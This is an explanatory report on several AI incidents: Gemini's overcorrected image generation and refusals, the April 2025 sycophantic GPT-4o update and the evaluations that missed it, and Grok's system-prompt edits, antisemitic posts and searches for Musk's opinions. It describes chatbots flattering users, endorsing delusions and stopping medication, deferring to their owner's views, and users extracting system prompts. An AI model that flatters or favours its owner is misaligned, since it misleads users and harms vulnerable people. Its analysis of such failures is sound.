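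Other measurements are less extreme and vary with the prompt. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) found that Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented white people by 20% in images of occupations, compared with United States census data. In *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026), Imagen 4 and GPT Image 2 usually drew groups with varied skin tones but showed less variety when they drew one person. A blunt instruction to show diversity can still overcorrect. When researchers added one to prompts for *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), xAI's Grok-2 drew few or no white people in several occupations.

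The 2026 studies concern people in general or in modern jobs, so they leave open how often the latest models get historical people wrong.

### Politics, overcorrection or poor testing

Thompson at first thought Google was just afraid of criticism. He changed his mind after users posted Gemini's written answers, including one in which Gemini wrote that it was hard to say whether Hitler or the repeal of net neutrality rules had done more harm. He concluded that some employees were using the company's power to promote their politics, and he wanted Google to remove them and the managers who had let them do it, up to and including Pichai. Former employees quoted in *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024) blamed a culture that put diversity ahead of excellence.

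The refusals to draw white couples are the best evidence for this view. Google cofounder Sergey Brin also admitted that its model "leans left in many cases", but said this was unintentional and that Google did not know why. The written answers are weaker evidence about the pictures, because the two may have come from different parts of the system. A picture of a Black Nazi soldier also serves no obvious political aim.

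Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* treats the episode as an overcorrection. Image models learn from pictures that underrepresent many groups, so they produce stereotypes unless developers intervene. Before release, Google employees found that the prompt "rapist" tended to produce dark-skinned people in its own image generator, according to Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025), which summarises an investigation by Wired. This explains why Google wanted to intervene, but not why it failed to exempt prompts about historical people. Hassabis said only that a well-intended feature had been applied "too bluntly", according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back ‘in a few weeks’* (2024).

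Brin offered a third explanation at an event in San Francisco. *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) quotes him as saying that Google had "definitely messed up" and that this was "mostly due to not thorough testing". This was a frank admission, but a more comfortable one for Google than admitting political bias. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the staff probably lacked the resources to do the work properly in the time available.

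Some of the insiders' accounts suggest that Google knew of the risks from testing and warnings but released the feature anyway. Wired's sources said that the employees who found the stereotypes had asked for more time and urged the product team to block all images of people. Solana's sources said the team had received a warning about "overdiversification" before launch.

These explanations are compatible, and the last two have the most support. Google was correcting a real bias, and either did not test the correction on historical prompts or did not act on the results. Politics could have played a smaller part without anyone intending it. Employees who worried mainly about showing too few people of colour would have written tests for that problem and might not have thought to check for the reverse. Google's test records could show whether this happened, but the company has not published them.

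### What politically motivated users found and what they missed

Many of the people who publicized the fault already believed that large technology companies were biased against white people, which helped them find it because they knew what to ask for. Morris quotes one user who proposed a game of trying to get Gemini to draw a white man and said he had not yet succeeded. Each attempt took seconds, and no one needed expertise to judge the result. The pictures also fit an argument that already had a large audience, so other people saw them quickly and tried the same prompts.

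Google acknowledged the errors, so the users' motive doesn't make their evidence false, but it did affect what they looked for. People searching for bias against white people had little reason to try the prompt "rapist", or to complain if a request for "a person" produced only white faces. Like other collections of screenshots, their posts don't show how often Gemini failed.

Many critics saw the pictures as proof of intent, so they did not need to find out how the fault worked. The New York Sun's *After a Campaign Against DEI, Trump Administration and Allies Turn Their Attention to ‘Woke’ Artificial Intelligence* describes how the launch made Gemini the symbol of "woke AI" for American conservatives.

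The most widely shared pictures showed white historical figures as people of other ethnicities. Asking Gemini for samurai or Maasai people, as Friedrich and colleagues later did with other models, would have been a useful further test. If Gemini had changed their ethnicity too, the cause would more likely have been a blunt rule applied to everyone. The accusation of political bias would have been much stronger if Gemini had changed only the white figures.

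## The flattering ChatGPT update, April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests, and the updated ChatGPT flattered people and approved of their bad ideas. Some of OpenAI's own testers had felt that something was wrong, but the company released the update because users in an A/B test had liked it. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release.

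### From release to rollback

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. It expected users to notice little and did not formally announce the change, although Sam Altman posted on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Over the weekend, many users posted examples of the chatbot's absurd praise.

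OpenAI staff changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the flattery. They began the rollback on Monday 28 April, and it took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Altman announced on Tuesday that all free users had the earlier version back and that paying users would follow, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*.

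OpenAI and one of its employees gave slightly different accounts of the cause. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at the company, wrote that it had launched with a system prompt that "had unintended behavior effects", according to VentureBeat (2025). In its detailed account of 2 May, OpenAI blamed training and mentioned the system prompt only as a quick way to reduce the damage. The original prompt may have worsened a fault from training, but OpenAI did not say how much it contributed.

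### What users posted

Many of the examples were merely silly. One user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. Josh Whiton, who calls himself an AI philosopher, asked about his IQ in deliberately misspelled and ungrammatical English. ChatGPT estimated it at 130 to 145 and added that comparing him to most people "almost insults the quality of mind you're aiming to develop". The writer Tim Urban asked for feedback on some chapters of a manuscript and said afterward that he felt like Mark Twain.

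Other answers could have hurt someone. ChatGPT enthusiastically encouraged a user who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet." The X account AISafetyMemes posted a prompt in which a supposed user claimed to have stopped taking medication and left a family that was sending radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) reports that people on Reddit compared similar replies about medication. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* describes ChatGPT reassuring people who said they had harmed animals. Another social media account posted screenshots it described as an endorsement of terrorism.

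Some of these users were obviously testing the chatbot, but that does little to excuse its answers. A person in a real psychotic episode could have typed the same message about radio signals, and ChatGPT could not have told the difference. A more serious limitation is that few people had put the same questions to the previous version, so the posts showed that ChatGPT was sycophantic but were poor evidence of how much the update had changed it. Altman blamed "the last couple of" updates, so part of the problem was older than that weekend.

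### How training came to reward flattery

OpenAI's update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so answers that resembled popular ones scored higher during reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

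An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan, and the model produces one candid answer and one flattering answer. The candid one scores 0.9 for quality and 0.4 for expected user ratings, and the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward is the quality score plus the ratings score multiplied by a weight:

| Weight on ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Answer that training favours |
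|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 1.02 | 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.87 | Candid |
| 0.6 | 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 1.14 | 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.14 | Neither |
| 0.8 | 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 1.22 | 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.32 | Flattering |

The engineers in this example have only increased the weight on ratings. Once that weight passes 0.6, training makes flattering answers more likely each time a similar choice comes up, even though nobody has decided to reward flattery and users' tastes have not changed.

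OpenAI said that each of its changes had looked beneficial on its own, and the same numbers show why such changes can still fail together. With starting weights of 1 on quality and 0.3 on ratings, the candid answer still wins by 1.10 to 1.05 if engineers raise only the ratings weight, to 0.5. It also wins, by 0.75 to 0.69, if they lower only the quality weight, to 0.7. If they do both, the flattering answer wins by 0.87 to 0.83.

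Researchers at Meta have since tested whether people's ratings favour agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which people had chosen between answers. In Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on anonymous models, voters preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, with the rest tied. In a dataset designed to capture diverse values, the gap was only 1.5 percentage points. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. But when Chatbot Arena users had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the gap in favour of agreement rose to 23.4 points.

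These collections did not include ChatGPT's own ratings, which OpenAI has not published. If its users were similar, their ratings would have contained a modest bias towards agreement, strongest in the personal conversations where it could do the most harm. Such a bias would matter little if the ratings were given little weight. This is consistent with *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which reports that staff traced the fault to giving too much weight to exchanges users had liked.

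Memory may also have contributed, though this is less certain. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, 14 models agreed inappropriately about seven percentage points more often on average. The test used synthetic users and was done after the update, so it makes OpenAI's suspicion plausible but doesn't confirm that memory played a part in April 2025.

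### How the update passed each check

OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Under the company's published principles, the model was not supposed to flatter users. Its researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research was not part of the release process. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

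Ordinary tests of knowledge can miss even extreme sycophancy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions and ran it on two tests. One was MMLU-Pro, which asks neutral exam questions. The other was their version of TruthfulQA, in which a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer and the researchers scored the model's final position.

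| Instructions to the model | Correct on MMLU-Pro | Correct on TruthfulQA after pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| None added | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Be supportive and criticise gently | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Agree with and validate the user | 53.6% | 8.7% |

A developer who looked only at the exam scores would have thought the four versions were about equally good. OpenAI's own tests were broader than MMLU-Pro, but the company said they were still not broad or deep enough to catch this fault.

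The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused mainly on malicious users, but the person who had stopped taking medication wanted approval and did not ask for dangerous information. OpenAI did not explain why its tests on suicide and health also failed to reveal the fault. The company may not have red-teamed the update, since it reserved red teaming for its most advanced models and risky new products. It considered this update minor, and its account does not mention any red teaming.

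The A/B test included real conversations, so it could have revealed the fault, but its results favoured the update. Engineers had made many versions of GPT-4o and picked a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Of those they tested on users, one that staff called HH did best. People preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI later conceded that the test had lacked the right measures to show sycophancy in enough detail.

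Spot checks came closest to finding the fault. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the newspaper that the team found HH felt off. It did too much to prolong conversations and used exaggerated language to validate users. Three employees said the team set up a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI, by contrast, says that some expert testers felt the behaviour was "slightly off" but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, because some testers were more worried about tone and style. If the employees are right, staff had identified the fault by name before release. The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with OpenAI's approval and others anonymously, but did not publish the messages, which would show who is right. In both accounts, the company received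 a warning and launched the update because of positive results from users.

The decision to release the update was wrong but understandable. Testers who know a chatbot well will probably find many changes of tone strange at first, and a company that held back every release for that reason would seldom release anything. But OpenAI could have measured what the testers had noticed before deciding. For example, staff could have written 30 prompts that each described a bad plan, then counted how many plans the old and new versions endorsed. If the old version had endorsed 6 and the new one 18, a difference that large would rarely arise by chance. The test would have taken an afternoon.

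OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch, even when the metrics look good. Its immediate remedy was to restore a version from late March, known internally as GG, which it described as more balanced. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of the sycophantic versions Altman had complained about. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

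### Why users approved in tests what they condemned in public

OpenAI confirmed that users in the A/B test liked the update, but members of the public complained about it. Nobody has shown why the reactions differed. The company's explanation is that it relied too much on short-term feedback and did not consider how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. The journalist Kelsey Piper had suggested something similar before OpenAI published its account. She compared the update to New Coke, the sweeter recipe that Coca-Cola introduced in 1985. New Coke had done well in taste tests, but the public rejected it. Piper argued that a flattering answer may win a single comparison, but people come to hate flattery when it is everywhere.

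This inference is reasonable, but it doesn't fully fit the reported results. People who tried HH were also more likely to return the next day, which suggests they didn't tire of it very quickly. The benefits may have outweighed the irritation for most of them. HH differed from its predecessor in more than tone, and an A/B test of a whole update can't separate the effect of better answers from the effect of more pleasing ones.

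The users who approved and the users who complained may also have been different people. OpenAI has not published the size of HH's lead, but if 55% of users preferred it, the other 45% would be 225 million of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than enough to fill social media with complaints. People who post about AI also tend to know more about it and may be quicker to notice empty praise.

Seeing the answers in screenshots probably also changed how people judged them. The person rating a flattering answer is usually the one being flattered, and may think the praise is deserved. Someone reading the same exchange on X has no such stake and just sees a chatbot praising a foolish plan. A thumbs-up from a delusional user would even have counted as evidence that the model was improving, though such conversations were presumably too rare to change average ratings much.

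### What controlled studies have measured

Other chatbots also affirm their users more than people would. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models from seven developers and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average. The forum's verdicts reflect one community's norms, but the result held when the researchers used judgements from paid online workers instead.

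The figure depends on what a study counts as sycophancy. *ELEPHANT* (2025) used a wider definition that included indirect criticism and acceptance of the user's assumptions. It found that eight models protected the user's self-image 47% more than humans did. Some of this is ordinary tact rather than a fault.

It also matters how researchers reach the chatbot. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, adapted two of *ELEPHANT*'s tests and put the same prompts to four chatbots through their consumer apps and their APIs. They collected 57,000 responses and scored four behaviours: validating the user, softening criticism, accepting the user's framing, and siding with both parties when each told the story of the same conflict. Across all four, the sycophancy rates were:

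| Chatbot | Consumer app | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek | 60.5% | 68.3% |

Three of the four chatbots were more sycophantic in the app, where most people use them, than through the API, so studies that rely on APIs may understate the problem. DeepSeek was more sycophantic through the API, mainly because that version sided with both parties in 82.3% of conflicts, compared with 43.0% in the app. Klem and Peters could not tell whether system prompts, filters or something else caused the differences.

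Evidence on whether people prefer sycophantic chatbots is more divided. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, and those who received them in the live chats were 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. Participants who received endorsing replies also felt more certain they were right and were less willing to apologise or make amends.

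Naveed and Fain similarly found that people rated a more candid chatbot lower. They had 200 people discuss three political topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. On a five-point scale, participants rated the version that put accuracy first 0.78 points lower for respect and 0.64 points lower for satisfaction than the version with no added instructions. But the two deliberately flattering versions did not score significantly higher than the version with no added instructions.

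The candid version may have scored lower because of its manner rather than its disagreement, since the instructions changed both. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that disagreement itself matters. When they varied only the warmth of the replies, participants' ratings of quality did not change significantly. But *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a study in which people judged conversations with chatbots, linked an excited tone to more trust and a stronger intention to use the chatbot.

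*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested whether people want more flattery than chatbots already give them. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or share it with a stranger. They consulted an ordinary chatbot before some decisions and one instructed to be more sycophantic before others. The extra sycophancy raised the share of arguments that supported the participant's first inclination from 62% to 77%. Participants rated this version 0.07 points out of five less useful and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again.

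These results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism, and most people preferred endorsement. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an already agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one, and found no demand for the extra agreeableness. The April update is closer to the second comparison, since GPT-4o was already agreeable. That makes it more likely that HH won its A/B test partly for reasons other than flattery, though neither study tested HH.

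Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, wrote during the April episode that sycophancy was "the inevitable result" of shaping chatbots' personalities with A/B tests. Cheng and colleagues also argue that developers have little reason to reduce a behaviour that brings users back. Conlon and Schwardmann sent standard requests for advice to 102 other models from 17 companies, and every one gave more arguments for the user's inclination than against it. This supports Shear's view that the problem goes beyond OpenAI. But Conlon and Schwardmann found no upward trend in this bias since 2024, so commercial pressure does not seem to be making models steadily more sycophantic.

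The studies' findings differ more sharply on harm. Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking to the ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite inclinations 0.22 standard deviations closer together, apparently because it gave them useful information despite its bias. Even the more sycophantic version did not push them further apart than having no chatbot. Cheng and colleagues had no group without AI advice, so they could not make that comparison. Their participants were also judging their own conduct in quarrels, where people have more reason to welcome support and a chatbot gets only one side of the story.

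### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI released a less flattering chatbot, as the public complaints in April had suggested users wanted, and a different group of users protested. The new model, GPT-5, replaced GPT-4o as the default, validated users less and resisted delusional thinking more. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems. Many users, however, found it cold. In *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, Roytburg (2025) reported that one user compared it to an "overworked secretary" and another wrote on Reddit, "I literally lost my only friend overnight with no warning".

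Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the launch but restored it within 24 hours after paying customers asked for it. Some subscribers had wanted more time to move creative work to the new model, and others preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Altman said that "way under" 1% of users had unhealthy relationships with ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, so even 0.1% would be 700,000 people.

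To measure the reaction on Reddit, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues classified 54,861 posts from the 30 days before and after two updates: the release of GPT-5 and a February 2023 change that removed erotic role-play from Replika, an AI companion app. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that the share of negative posts rose from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum and from 13% to 38% on Replika's. Some people said their chatbot was gone or had become someone else.

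Heavy users are more likely to post on such forums, so the figures don't show how many customers missed GPT-4o. Some of the negative posts after GPT-5's launch may also have been about other faults in the new model. Still, some users were sad to lose GPT-4o because of what they had got from it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some users credited ChatGPT's validation with helping their mental health, while others thought constant praise had made its feedback meaningless.

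OpenAI responded by offering a choice of personalities, including "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". It was also worried about losing customers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by year-end. By then, lawsuits over harm in private conversations were adding pressure to keep ChatGPT safe.

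On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its newer models were now warmer and easier to customise, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That could still have been hundreds of thousands of people, and some of them began building their own versions of it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI removed the model from the app on 13 February but kept it available to programmers through the API.

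## Users find instructions and searches that favour Grok's owner, 2025 to 2026

In 2025, Grok sometimes favoured its owner, Elon Musk. Users suspected xAI several times that year of owner-directed steering, which means shaping a chatbot's answers to favour the views or interests of the person or company that controls it. In February and May, xAI confirmed that someone had added a political instruction to Grok's system prompt. The later incidents had less obvious causes, and xAI never properly explained the last one.

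People can talk to Grok privately or mention @grok in a post on X and get a public reply. The private chatbot and the reply account have separate system prompts, so a fault can affect only one of them. A public reply is better evidence than a screenshot of a private chat because anyone can open it on X until somebody deletes it.

### An instruction to ignore sources, February 2025

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025. When users asked who spread the most misinformation on X, it often named Musk and President Donald Trump. Over the weekend of 22 and 23 February, some users noticed that it had stopped doing so.

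Users found the reason by switching on the "Think" setting, which displays the reasoning the model writes before it answers. The reasoning referred to instructions not to mention Trump or Musk, according to TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions of Trump* (2025). TechCrunch's reporter reproduced the result once. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reports that a user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of the system prompt. The prompt instructed Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

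Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed the instruction. He said an employee who had come from OpenAI added it without asking anyone, that xAI removed it as soon as people pointed it out, and that "Elon was not involved at any point" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He also argued that the episode showed the value of letting users see the prompt. The Decoder objected in *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) that the prompt itself told Grok never to display it. Babuschkin replied that this was only meant to stop Grok from including the prompt in answers by accident.

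Users could see the prompt in practice, and that probably shortened the incident. But when The Decoder asked the same question again in April, Grok answered that it was difficult to identify the biggest spreader. Grok 2 and Grok 3 both kept giving this answer when the site reworded the question or followed up, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The site suspected that xAI had adjusted the models in some other way. That is plausible, but a change in the search results that both models used could have had the same effect.

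### "White genocide" in unrelated replies, May 2025

Early on 14 May, @grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers. Musk, who comes from South Africa, had often promoted similar claims. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that users had asked about HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, was the first to document the replies, and that CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed the pattern. When users complained that an answer was off topic, Grok sometimes apologised and then returned to South Africa.

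The irrelevance of the replies suggested that the system prompt was the cause. A bias learned from training data would normally appear in answers about South Africa, not baseball. A system prompt comes before every conversation, so a badly worded instruction can affect all of them. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, two computer scientists told 404 Media that someone who wanted to change a bot's answers very quickly, and didn't care about the side effects, would edit the prompt.

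An edited prompt seems the likelier explanation for Grok's irrelevant replies, because they started suddenly and stopped within hours. Changing the neural network itself can also make a chatbot keep raising an irrelevant subject. In 2024 Anthropic found the parts of Claude's network that represented the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified them, which produced a version that kept mentioning the bridge. But this takes much more work than editing a prompt.

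xAI confirmed the simpler explanation on the evening of 15 May. It said that an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 a.m. the previous day had directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company did not publish the instruction or say who had written it. It promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a website where developers share code, and to add stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring.

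When xAI published the prompts, heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* found mostly technical instructions and no evidence that they influenced the content of answers. xAI had already restored the earlier prompt, so this finding doesn't contradict the company's account, but outsiders could not examine the version that had caused the trouble.

### Why a chatbot's account of its instructions is weak evidence

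During the May incident, Grok gave conflicting answers when users and reporters asked it to explain its behaviour. It told several users that it had instructions to treat white genocide as real, but denied to CNBC that anyone had programmed it to promote the idea. It also gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the text of the new instruction. Platformer warned against trusting that text, because chatbots make things up. xAI's later statement supported the general claim but not Grok's exact wording.

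A chatbot may copy its real system prompt, as Bing Chat did, or invent one. A user who asks why it keeps discussing white genocide has already suggested what an invented instruction would say. The chatbot may also repeat other people's theories that it has found online. It normally has no record of its own training, so it cannot look up which answers were rewarded.

A yes-or-no question produces even weaker evidence. In July 2025, a user asked Grok 4 Heavy, available on a $300-a-month plan, for its system prompt, and it replied that it could not show the prompt. The user asked whether this was because the prompt explicitly told it not to, and Grok answered "Yes". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, first treated this as a sign of secrecy. He later added that formatting tags in the prompt might have stopped the app from displaying it. A user had apparently got round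 this by asking for the tags in a different form, although Grok might instead have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a search.

The evidence is better when separate accounts get the same words from a chatbot, as happened when two students extracted Bing Chat's rules in 2023. The February instruction is also well established because Babuschkin confirmed it.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

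On 8 July @grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Users saw the posts directly on X, and xAI suspended the replies that evening.

In an apology a few days later, xAI blamed a code update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the update had brought old, discarded instructions back into use for 16 hours. Staff traced the fault with ablations, tests that remove parts of a system to see which ones matter, and identified three instructions:

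- One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- The third told it to reply "just like a human", keep the exchange engaging and avoid repeating what the post had already said.

According to xAI, these lines made Grok put an engaging reply ahead of its values and reinforce hate speech from earlier in the thread. Microsoft had blamed similar mirroring for some of Bing Chat's hostile replies, but Grok was following an instruction in its prompt.

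Outsiders instead suspected two lines that xAI had added to its published prompts over the holiday weekend of 4 July, as PolitiFact describes. Grok was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that users had already connected these lines with a shift to the right.

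The timing fits xAI's explanation better. The new lines were in place over the weekend, but the worst posts came on 8 July, within hours of the code update. The published lines may still have contributed. xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims from Grok 3, apparently in response to the posts, but kept it in Grok 4.

Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the line about offending politically correct people and found that xAI had never published it. Someone relying on those prompts therefore could not have reached xAI's explanation.

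Musk gave two more explanations. On 9 July he said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", although Engadget reports that Grok made some of the Nazi references without being asked to. On 12 July, in a post reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem with the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in at the level of the base model. Offensive material learned in training, instructions that made it more likely to appear, and provocation by users could all have worked together. But praise for Hitler did not serve Musk's interests, so the posts are poor evidence that Grok was deliberately steered in his favour. They look more like an accidental result of wanting a provocative chatbot.

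### Grok 4 searches for Musk's posts

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and users soon noticed that it looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. The data scientist Jeremy Howard posted a recording in which he asked for its view on Israel and Palestine. Howard counted 54 citations about Musk out of 64, according to *Grok searches for Elon Musk’s opinion before answering tough questions*, an article from The Verge. Other users reported similar searches on immigration and abortion.

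The programmer Simon Willison paid $22.50 for an account to check. He asked, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict", and asked for a one-word answer. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduces the full trace, the record of reasoning and searches that the app displays. Grok first wrote that it had no personal opinions but that a search might help with a controversial topic. It searched the web for Musk's stance on the conflict, then searched X for posts from Musk's account containing "Israel", "Palestine", "Gaza" or "Hamas". The searches returned ten web pages and 19 posts. Grok wrote that it was looking at Musk's views "to see if they guide the answer", then answered "Israel".

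He also described a run by another user, @wasted_alpha, and tried a different wording that this user had suggested:

| Wording | Tester | What Grok searched | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Who do you support" | Willison | The web for Musk's stance, then Musk's posts on X | "Israel" |
| "Who do you support" | @wasted_alpha | Grok's own posts on X, then the web for Grok's stance | "Palestine" |
| "Who should one support" | Willison | Three searches of the web and two of X | A long answer with a table of arguments |

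A trace contains the searches that the software ran and the text that the model generated around them. The search of Musk's account shows that Grok looked for his views, whatever the reason, and the results became part of the model's input. The generated text may describe the real reason for a step, or it may just be a plausible comment on it.

Grok searched for Musk's posts, but it might have answered "Israel" without them. In the run where it searched for its own views, it answered "Palestine", which suggests that the sources mattered, but two answers could easily differ by chance. A tester could check by asking the question 50 times with search available and 50 times without it, then comparing the answers.

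### How a model can favour its owner without an instruction

Willison looked for an instruction from xAI telling Grok to consult Musk and did not find one. Grok readily printed its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. The prompt included an instruction to search for sources representing all parties on controversial subjects. A chatbot's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, so Grok may have left out an instruction about Musk. But a deliberate attempt to hide one seems unlikely, because the prompt also allowed Grok to reveal its instructions to users who explicitly asked.

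Willison's best guess was that Grok looked for Musk's opinion because it could infer that Musk owned the company that built it. The prompt identified the model as Grok 4, built by xAI, and its training data presumably included many statements that Musk owns xAI. When a user asks what "you" think, the model has no opinion of its own to give, but it can look up what Grok, xAI or Musk has already said. Musk's views are easy to find because he posts constantly on X, which Grok can search.

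The change of wording supports this explanation. "Who should one support" calls for a judgement about the conflict and has no "you" for the model to identify. An instruction to follow Musk on the Middle East should have affected both questions. But each wording needed many more runs, because if Grok searched for Musk's views half the time regardless of wording, Willison would still have had a one in four chance of seeing such a search with the first question and not with the second.

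On 15 July xAI gave nearly the same explanation. According to the company, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, but because it knew it was Grok 4 from xAI, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could "align itself with the company". xAI also described a related fault. Grok had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". Like Bing Chat in 2023, Grok was finding news of its own earlier failures and treating it as information about itself.

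To fix the searches, xAI added a line to the system prompt requiring answers to come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Willison noted that xAI also instructed the model to avoid searching when asked about Grok's identity or preferences, with the warning that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) also reported the company's explanation and the new prompt.

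These instructions could stop the searches without removing the model's tendency to treat Musk's opinion as its own. xAI's account also doesn't explain why the model had that tendency. Perhaps any model that knew who owned it would behave this way when it could search its owner's posts. Or post-training may have rewarded answers that agreed with Musk, either deliberately or because the people rating them shared his views. The July traces would look much the same either way.

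### Praise for Musk, November 2025

Around 20 November, users found that @grok would call Musk the best at almost anything. It said he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein, and picked him over Peyton Manning for the 1998 American football draft. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* lists these and much cruder examples. Users proposed increasingly strange contests to see whether Musk would ever lose. xAI appeared to delete many of the replies.

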